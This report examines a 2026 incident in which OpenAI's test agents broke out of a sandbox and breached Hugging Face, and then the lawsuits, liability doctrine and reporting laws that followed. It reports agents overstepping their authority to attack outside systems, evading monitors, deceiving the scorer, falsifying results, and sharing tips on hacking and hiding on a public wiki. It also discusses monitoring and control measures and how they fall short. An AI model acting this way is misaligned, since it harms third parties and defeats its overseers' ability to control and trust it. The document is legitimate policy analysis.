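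The earlier history came out on 5 August, when OpenAI's researchers spoke at Black Hat, a security conference. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI agents rebuilt internal message board in lead-up to Hugging Face breach* (2026), they said that agents in separate experiments had found one another and built on each other's work for about two months. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had not published this in a blog post or written report, although companies usually publish one after a security incident, and that the organisers had approached OpenAI about speaking. OpenAI published a written account of the May observation and the June alert on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement.

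Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI still left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR reports that OpenAI instructed them to use only the intended flaw. Without the full prompt, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI also told the agents to stay off the internet, and so cannot fully judge how clearly it limited their authority.

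In September, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also used a public website as a message board. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site about programming. The agents had spent about two months there exchanging tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors. When the site's moderators began to delete the pages in June, an agent posted a way around the deletions on a backup page.

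The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, which the researchers took as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out about it. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity. It called the case similar to others it had disclosed and said the industry had no standard for reporting such incidents.

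The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI's staff knew about the wiki before 7 July. If they did, they had one more reason not to resume the tests. The wiki's moderators spent time removing the agents' pages from a site that OpenAI had no permission to use this way. Hugging Face had a security team and could compare evidence with OpenAI within days, while the moderators had only account names, about half of which referred to OpenAI.

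### OpenAI's changes

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. It shut down the research model over the following days and stopped training it altogether on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

OpenAI is rebuilding its sandboxes so that an agent can no longer escape through one faulty service. High-risk tests are barred from reaching the internet, even indirectly, and separate controls enforce this at different levels in case an agent defeats one. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

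OpenAI's changes to how staff handle alerts and incidents best fit the failures of May and June. Monitors now read the reasoning of capable models in all training and testing that involves tools, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, responders let the test continue although they knew the alert was genuine. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it if the system had classed the alert as serious enough. OpenAI is also defining which teams must be told about such incidents and who may approve a restart, because the leaders who restarted the tests in July lacked information that others in the company already had.

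OpenAI's evidence that these measures work comes mostly from replaying the incident. It calculates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved them with hindsight to detect this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch an attack that unfolds differently.

In another experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its customers made models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. A reduction of that size would be valuable, but it might not have prevented the breach. It would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials and shared them with the rest.

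Earlier repairs had also been incomplete. The agents rebuilt their message board within about two days after the new store went into service. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down one more version of the research model, six days after reporting that the whole family had been shut down.

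The new monitoring also depends on models continuing to write out reasoning that people and other models can follow. The July agents did so even when they were planning to deceive the scorer. Nolan reports that OpenAI's tests of its next model, Astra, found a substantial decline in how much its written reasoning reveals about possible misconduct. Monitors that would have caught the July agents may therefore miss similar behaviour in Astra, which makes sandboxes and checks on agents' actions more important.

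## Who is liable when no person intended the break-in: the lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI has admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody has produced evidence that a person at OpenAI told them to. On 29 September 2026, a New York non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the breach. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appeared to be the first public case of its kind against an AI developer. The main obstacle is that hacking laws mostly punish people who intentionally or knowingly enter a computer.

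### What LASST claims

LASST accuses OpenAI of violating section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-access law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. LASST also alleges that OpenAI took or used data and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code designed, for example, to damage or transmit information without the owner's permission.

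Section 502 allows the owner of a computer or its data to sue for losses. LASST did not own any of the computers or data that the agents accessed, so it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private claimant challenge a business practice on the ground that it breaks another law. Courts cannot award damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST asks for no money beyond its lawyers' fees.

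LASST wants an injunction that forbids OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through agents. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes this would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). But the injunction as worded might change little, because the Penal Code already forbids the same conduct and OpenAI could still answer after another breach that nobody had known. A judge could more easily enforce a specific order, such as one to keep hacking tests off the internet. LASST's request for any other proper relief leaves room for such an order.

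OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the breach a serious incident and the suit "completely without merit".

The case could end before a judge considers who is liable for an agent's actions. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the breach. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. But the court required the spending to be separate from the cost of preparing a lawsuit. OpenAI can argue that LASST, a group of lawyers that studied the incident and then sued over it, did not keep the two separate. It can also argue that briefing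 people about AI accidents is LASST's normal work.

### Hugging Face and the state of California

Hugging Face would have no such difficulty, but has chosen not to sue. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the attack a crime and asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. Hugging Face also wanted full records of the agents' actions. OpenAI had agreed to neither demand by 27 July, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*.

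Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thought Delangue was hinting that his company was too small to fight a leading AI developer in court. Delangue also described OpenAI as a good partner. Whitmer said there were "structural reasons" for Hugging Face's inaction. A platform that hosts AI companies' models has an obvious commercial reason not to sue one of the largest of them.

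Hugging Face could still change its mind, because the time limit for a civil claim is two years under the federal hacking law and three under section 502. A private settlement might serve it better, but would set no precedent for victims with less bargaining power, such as the moderators of the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. He does not have to show that his office lost anything. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and created a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community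 shares.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total would depend on what the court counts as a violation. Counting each of the 700 attacking agents would produce a penalty of $1.75 million for each of the two OpenAI entities, a small sum for such a company. The penalty could be enormous if the court instead counted each Californian misled by a safety promise. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported Pusateri's reply that the suit singled OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

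The nuisance claim may avoid the problem of intent. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was hazardous. By analogy, Bonta would have to prove that OpenAI knew its tests were dangerous, but not that anyone knew the agents were entering Hugging Face. The alert of 27 June, after which staff let a test continue, is good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. It is less clear that break-ins at separate organisations interfere with a right the public holds in common.

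Also in November, four non-profits, whose lawyers include Whitmer, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also cites incidents that happened outside tests of hacking skill, including a false report that an agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. By early December the press had reported no ruling in LASST's suit, and the two later cases had barely begun.

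### Intent in computer-crime law

Amazon and Perplexity argued over whether a customer's permission made an agent's access lawful under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nobody can make that argument about Hugging Face's servers, which the agents entered without anyone's permission. A prosecutor's difficulty would be the state of mind the Act requires. It varies between offences, and the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 divides them in a similar way:

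| Provision | State of mind about the entry or act | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2), obtaining information | Intends to access without authorisation | None required |
| CFAA (a)(4), fraud | Knows that the access is unauthorised and intends to defraud | Must further the fraud and obtain something of value |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A), sending harmful code or commands | Knows that he or she is sending them | Intends damage |
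| CFAA (a)(5)(B), reckless damage | Intends to access without authorisation | Reckless about damage |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C), damage and loss | Intends to access without authorisation | None required |
| UK section 1, unauthorised access | Intends to obtain or enable access, and knows it is unauthorised | None required |
| UK section 3, impairing a computer | Knows that the act is unauthorised | Intends impairment or is reckless about it |

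Subsection (a)(2) fits the breach best, since the agents copied private code and datasets. It originally applied to people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed this to "intentionally", partly out of concern for people who access someone else's files by accident. The Justice Department also tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

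The most useful precedent is the prosecution of Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student who in November 1988 released a program that copied itself between computers by exploiting security flaws and guessing passwords. He wanted to demonstrate the flaws and meant the program to go unnoticed, but it spread much faster than he had calculated and crashed computers across the country. The law at the time punished intentional unauthorised access that prevented others from using their computers and caused at least $1,000 in losses. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he had intended the losses.

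In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York disagreed. It held that "intentionally" applied to the access, not the damage, so it did not matter that Morris had never wanted to crash anything. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

*Morris* helps a prosecutor because it shows that a defendant can be guilty despite miscalculating the harm. It also shows that a person can intentionally access computers he has never heard of, because Morris's program, like OpenAI's agents, found its own targets. But Morris wanted his program to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI wanted its agents to break into targets built for the test. To be guilty, an operator must therefore intend the agent to enter a computer without authorisation, not just intend to run it.

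An operator who tells an agent to get a rival's price list from the rival's private server is in the same position as Morris, even if the agent picks the method. But an operator lacks the required intent if they put an agent in a sandbox and honestly believe the sandbox is sealed, even if that belief is careless. OpenAI's position after 27 June falls between these cases, because its responders knew that agents were reaching systems outside the test and let the test continue.

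Criminal law usually treats a person as knowing that a result will follow if he is aware that it is practically certain, and as reckless if he consciously ignores a substantial risk. On the public evidence, recklessness describes OpenAI's staff much better than knowledge does, since nobody has shown that they expected an attack on an outside company. But the CFAA does not criminalize reckless access. Subsection (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, and only if a prosecutor also proves that the access was intentional.

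Two lawyers who spoke to Johnson disagreed about how long this defence will last. Elimu Kajunju, who specialises in privacy and AI, argued that only the first company to have such an incident could say it had not known what its agents might do. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, would not pursue a CFAA charge under the law's current wording. Bailey's view seems safer for now. Earlier break-ins make the next one foreseeable, which matters a great deal in a negligence case, but they don't prove that anyone intended it. Kajunju's argument would become convincing if a company kept using a test environment from which agents escaped nearly every time.

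Intent is also hard to establish inside a company, because prosecutors normally have to show that some employee, acting within the scope of the job, had the guilty state of mind. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the tests in July did not know what other staff had seen in May and June. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court allowed a jury to add together what different employees knew. Other courts have hesitated to do the same with intent, because combining the states of mind of employees who each lack a guilty purpose does not create one. Even if a jury combined everything OpenAI's staff knew, it would show only that the company knew of a serious risk.

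The agents' own words cannot easily establish that a person intended the break-in, although one agent wrote that it had permission to attack only the target server. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" throughout the published reports, which he said would then read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". That is true, but it depends on the substitution. If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in the Amazon case, its written reasoning is evidence of what it was likely to do, not of what its operator wanted.

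British law would probably lead to the same result. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, the intent need not be directed at any particular computer, so someone who did what Morris did would be guilty. An operator who was merely reckless would not be guilty, because the section requires them to know that the access is unauthorised. The AI Security Institute could argue that it lacked this knowledge when its own agents tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project.

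The UK Act gives victims no right to sue, but the CFAA does if their losses are large enough. They have to prove the same state of mind that a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. Congress also ruled out CFAA claims for negligent software design, so Hugging Face could not use the CFAA to sue OpenAI just for building a bad sandbox.

### What AB 316 changes

Section 502 of the California code is somewhat easier to satisfy than the CFAA because it requires knowledge rather than intent and expressly covers a person who causes access. According to Lotz, LASST alleges both that the agents themselves "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this with either actual knowledge or "willful blindness".

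Wilful blindness is hard to prove. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court required that the defendant believe a fact to be highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. OpenAI did not monitor the agents' written reasoning during the test, but to prove wilful blindness, LASST would need evidence that someone left the reasoning unread to avoid learning about break-ins. Internal messages might contain such evidence, but LASST can demand them only if its case is not dismissed first.

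LASST relies on AB 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, to attribute the agents' conduct to OpenAI. Since 1 January 2026, the section has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from pleading that the system "autonomously caused the harm". It applies to OpenAI, which was both developer and user. It would also bar an airline in Air Canada's position from arguing in a Californian court that its chatbot was responsible for its own words.

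AB 316 removes only one defence. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendant may still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a negligence case, OpenAI could not deny responsibility on the ground that the agents chose to attack, but it could argue that a careful company would not have foreseen the attack.

The difference is harder to see when the claim requires knowledge. "No employee knew" denies an element that LASST has to prove, but in practice it comes close to saying that the agents acted alone. LASST will want the court to treat the two statements as equivalent. That would turn a ban on one defence into a rule that a company is deemed to know whatever its AI agents have written down. The legislature did not enact such a rule, so a court will probably decline to infer one. Another difficulty is that the section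 applies to an AI alleged to have harmed the plaintiff. LASST's harm is a few dozen hours of staff time, while the break-in was at Hugging Face.

### Four civil claims on the same facts

If Hugging Face sued OpenAI in California to recover a hypothetical $2 million spent on investigators, new credentials and rebuilt servers, it could try several claims that do not depend on anyone's intent.

Negligence is the most promising claim. Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. California's Civil Code generally makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Hugging Face would need to show only that OpenAI could have predicted harm of this general kind, not this particular attack. By 27 June OpenAI knew that agents chosen for their hacking skill, with their safeguards off,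 were getting around its network controls.

American lawyers often judge negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. If a week's pause would have cost OpenAI $100,000 and an escape would have cost outsiders $5 million, the pause was worthwhile at any risk above 2 per cent. The risk was surely higher than that after two months in which agents had repeatedly reached the internet. Causation is also fairly simple, because the attack happened only after OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

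OpenAI would point out that Hugging Face's server had been tricked into disclosing its own credentials, and that users had left theirs in a public dataset. In California, shared fault reduces damages proportionately but does not defeat the claim. The type of loss is a greater problem for Hugging Face. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that had lost trade because of a nearby gas leak, since the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The cost of rebuilding a hacked server looks more like property damage than lost trade does, but OpenAI would argue that copying data and running commands does no damage.

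Under *product liability*, Hugging Face would have to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. In California, even a bystander who never bought the product can sue. But this form of liability applies to companies that put products on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased prototype. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards switched off, and OpenAI sells that model only with them on.

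Proving the defect might be no easier. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Courts weigh the risks partly by asking whether a safer design was feasible. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), AI developers may argue that nobody can trace a given output to a particular piece of programming and so identify what a better design would have changed. Hugging Face could avoid this argument by criticising the software around the model, such as the package store that gave the agents a route to the internet, but its claim would then look like negligence again.

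Twelve cases that a San Francisco court grouped in February may clarify how these rules apply to language models. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, for instance by endorsing suicidal ideas. They have advantages over Hugging Face because OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public and people were injured.

*Strict liability for dangerous activities* goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts apply it to activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of serious harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The hacking test resembles *Rylands* in that OpenAI also kept something dangerous on its premises and it got out. But Hugging Face's best evidence of negligence would weaken this claim. If OpenAI could have prevented the breach by sealing the network and heeding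 its alerts, then reasonable care does control the risk. Courts have also mostly reserved the doctrine for physical harm.

Hugging Face's last option would be *employer-style responsibility*, which can apply even when employees disobey orders. If 700 junior security testers had hacked Hugging Face to do well in an exercise OpenAI had set, OpenAI would very probably have to pay. But the doctrine requires a wrong by an employee, and software is not an employee. A judge could extend the rule by analogy, and might cite AB 316 in support, but that would be new law.

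### Standards for the agent's conduct

Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that courts should judge AI systems by objective standards rather than by state of mind, as negligence law already does with people, and hold the humans and companies behind those systems responsible. Under this approach, a court would ask whether a reasonable security tester, told to attack one server, would have broken into Hugging Face instead. It could answer no without deciding whether an agent knows or wants anything.

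This would provide the wrongful act that a claim modelled on employer liability requires, and it would let courts use Ohm's substitution without pretending that the agents were employees. It is better suited to compensation than to punishment, because a criminal conviction carries a moral judgement that most people would hesitate to pass on an employee for software's unreasonable behaviour.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, goes further and proposes that developers design agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, even when a user orders them to. The few agents in OpenAI's test that declined to join the attack suggest that such refusals are possible. But an agent can follow the law only if it gets the facts right, and in Anthropic's tests Claude Mythos 5 persuaded itself that real computers were part of a simulation. Following the law is also harder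 in a hacking test, because the developer has switched off the agent's usual refusals. The agent would have to attack a target whose owner had consented and leave every other computer alone.

### The Senate hearing and the bills

On 30 September, the day after LASST sued, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by "rogue" AI agents. Its chairman, the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Hawley summarised the rule he wanted as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He favours holding developers to product-liability standards, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his call for new regulation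 put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

Ohm testified that existing law offers some ways to assign liability, including negligence, product liability and the rules against unfair or deceptive practices. But he expected "a lot of confusing case law" and preferred a clear statute. He urged senators to consider strict liability for agents that cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. His proposal might not have helped Hugging Face, the main victim of the attack, because nobody was killed or injured and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure.

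Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both the developers and the operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It makes sense to include both. An operator who gave an agent reckless instructions would escape liability if the law covered only developers, while covering only operators might force a small firm to pay for a flaw in a model it had no means of inspecting. The distinction would not matter in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI was both developer and operator.

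Which cases the criminal part of any such law covers depends on the state of mind it requires. If Congress keeps the CFAA's intent requirement, the law will not cover a case like OpenAI's. If Congress doesn't specify a state of mind, courts will probably require some form of guilty mind, as they usually do for serious crimes. An alternative is to follow the UK's Bribery Act 2010, under which a company commits an offence when someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. With a similar offence for hacking by AI agents, prosecutors would not have to find an employee who intended the break-in, and a company with sound containment would have a defence.

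Two other proposals deal with civil claims. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would lower the barriers to lawsuits by outsiders against the companies that develop AI, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That clause describes the Hugging Face breach almost exactly. Much would depend on how the final text defined an unintended action and which losses it covered. None of these proposals was law in early December.

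### The argument over strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever runs a dangerous activity pays for the harm it causes, even if they were not careless. The economic case for it comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose that a hacking test is worth $6,000 to its developer but, even with every reasonable precaution, has a 1 per cent chance of causing outsiders $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, which is more than the test is worth. Under a negligence rule, a careful developer would run the test anyway, because it would not have to pay for the harm. Under strict liability, it would drop the test or make it safer.

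Strict liability would also leave victims with less to prove. To prove negligence, a victim has to show which precaution was missing, and the developer holds nearly all the records. Even METR depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Under strict liability, a victim would need to prove only that the developer's agents had caused the harm, which Hugging Face and OpenAI could establish within days by comparing logs.

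In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, another law professor, supports strict liability for advanced AI but thinks the threat of ordinary damages is too weak, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company owns. He would therefore allow punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. The July breach might qualify, because the agents had administrator-level access to a platform from which many companies download their models. However, a jury would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen, and defendants could reasonably call any estimate a guess.

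Opponents worry first about lost innovation. A developer pays for the harm but does not receive all the benefits, so strict liability could discourage tests that are good for the public. If the $6,000 test also taught other companies how to prevent $50,000 worth of break-ins, cancelling it would be a mistake. This is a serious objection for tests that can't be made safer, but often they can be. If a sealed network cut the chance of an escape from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the expected harm would fall to $1,000, and the developer could afford to run the test.

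At the hearing, this worry was mostly about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing development would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not slow down too, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents operate unchecked. Whoever is right about China, paying for the damage when an agent hacks someone else's servers is much less drastic than pausing development.

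A stronger objection is that liability could discourage security testing. A university group or a non-profit such as METR could not pay for the damage from an intrusion on the scale of July's. If insurers refused to cover such groups, the groups might stop testing dangerous models, and the public would know less about those models. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by capping an independent tester's liability and making the developer that supplied the unfiltered model pay the rest. Tests confined to systems whose owners have consented would not be affected.

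Strict liability could also give companies a reason to hide incidents, but negligence law gives them a stronger one, because an honest account of what went wrong is the best evidence of carelessness a claimant could have.

Finally, some people doubt that new laws are needed or would help. Bailey told Johnson that even an amended CFAA might not solve the problem, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology. A civil rule could also be neutral if it applied to anyone who runs software that selects its own targets, including both Morris's program and a language model. The argument that existing law is enough is harder to judge. Hugging Face has a good negligence claim apart from the doubt about its type of loss, and a ruling in its favour would make a new statute less urgent. But no court will rule on the claim as long as Hugging Face prefers to negotiate, so the next victim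 will have to decide whether to sue without knowing if the law covers the cost of cleaning up.

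## Which public rules covered the 2026 incidents

Reporting laws can take effect sooner than lawsuits over who pays for a break-in, because they require a company to tell a government what its AI has done even if no victim complains. California had such a law in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but a state official concluded that the breach fell below the law's threshold. The European Union's rules probably required a report, though largely because some of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had released to the public two days earlier.

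The table applies the main rules and proposals to the breach, including those that were not yet in force.

| Rule | Status in July 2026 | Would it require a report of the breach? | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | In force | Probably not: no injuries and limited damage | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York, and SB 315, Illinois | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | 72 hours in New York | $1 million for a first violation in New York |
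| EU AI Act | Reporting duty in force; fines possible from 2 August | Probably yes | "Without undue delay"; five days under a voluntary code | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Published, voluntary | No | None | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US Congress | Introduced on 23 July | Probably not: it exempts structured testing | Not law | Not law |
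| White House commitments | Signed in September, voluntary | No; they concern audits and internal controls | Auditor by 31 December | None announced |

### California's threshold

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The act recognises four kinds of incident:

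| Incident | Condition | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Someone enters, alters or copies a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | "results in death or bodily injury" | No injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Far below either figure |
| Loss of control of a model | "causing death or bodily injury" | Control lost, but no injury |
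| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the breach "did not meet the threshold", the news site Mission Local reported. He was clearly right about loss of control. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without permission, but under the act, loss of control counts only if somebody dies or is injured.

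Whether the agents used deception in the act's sense is harder to decide. In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) thought it far from clear that the breach met every condition, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Nobody had yet reported whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after both that analysis and Snow's testimony, METR disclosed that some agents had falsified results in their own transcripts. Even if the falsified results did not mislead OpenAI's monitors, a failed attempt might count, because the act requires only that a model use deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring.

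The exception for evaluations doesn't obviously help OpenAI, because it covers only tests meant to elicit deception and ExploitGym measures hacking. Mission Local describes the law as applying to incidents outside an evaluation, which makes the exception sound broader than it is.

The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could point out that the damage was modest. The state could answer that the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes an unsupervised cyberattack causing $1 billion in damage, and point to the control the agents gained over Hugging Face's servers. The developer is the first to decide whether the requirement is met, and could decide either way in good faith.

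SB 53 covers the other incidents even less well. In the AI Security Institute's tests, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 deceived a volunteer on GitHub, but the act covers only deception of the developer. The act may not have covered OpenAI's prototype at all, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published with proposed amendments to SB 53, notes that public data do not show whether the prototype passed that threshold. LawAI expects models below the threshold to overtake today's best, because developers keep getting more from the same computing power.

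SB 53 also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to METR's guide to the law, this makes a company's own commitments legally binding. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI committed in its framework to particular safeguards for internal tests, letting the test continue on 27 June may have violated SB 53 even if the breach was not reportable. Only the Attorney General can sue over such a violation.

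Even if the breach had qualified, the state might have learned little from OpenAI's report. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, so the report would have been due by 4 August. It had to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified, whether the incident involved internal use, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. OpenAI's public announcement of 21 July already contained more than that. The report would also have been exempt from California's public records law.

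### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. Arnold and Llerena write that the two laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does. The breach would therefore raise the same doubts in all three states.

New York came close to adopting a broader test. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered models acting on their own in ways no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers replaced this test with California's definition before the act took effect. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a bill with a similar test, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face breach. He is probably right, because the agents acted on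 their own and got past OpenAI's controls, but somebody would still have had to judge whether the breach had made critical harm more likely.

The state laws differ mainly in their reporting deadlines, fines, administering agencies and audit requirements. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A comparison by the accounting firm KPMG shows that reports in New York go to the Department of Financial Services, while the state's emergency management agency administers the Illinois law. Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

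CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus among the states on requiring safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples. Companies benefit when several states share one definition. But a state that copies California's definition also copies its condition that a loss of control counts only if someone is hurt.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system or model and put it on the market or into use under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. The act has no separate category for agents, but its definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy", so an agent is an AI system built on a general-purpose model. In the Denver trip, the model's developer is the provider of the model, the company that sells the assistant is the provider of the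 system, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that builds its own agent on someone else's model can be both its provider and its deployer.

Most duties on deployers concern uses that the act classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets credit. For these uses, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Neither rebooking a flight nor taking a hacking test counts as high-risk.

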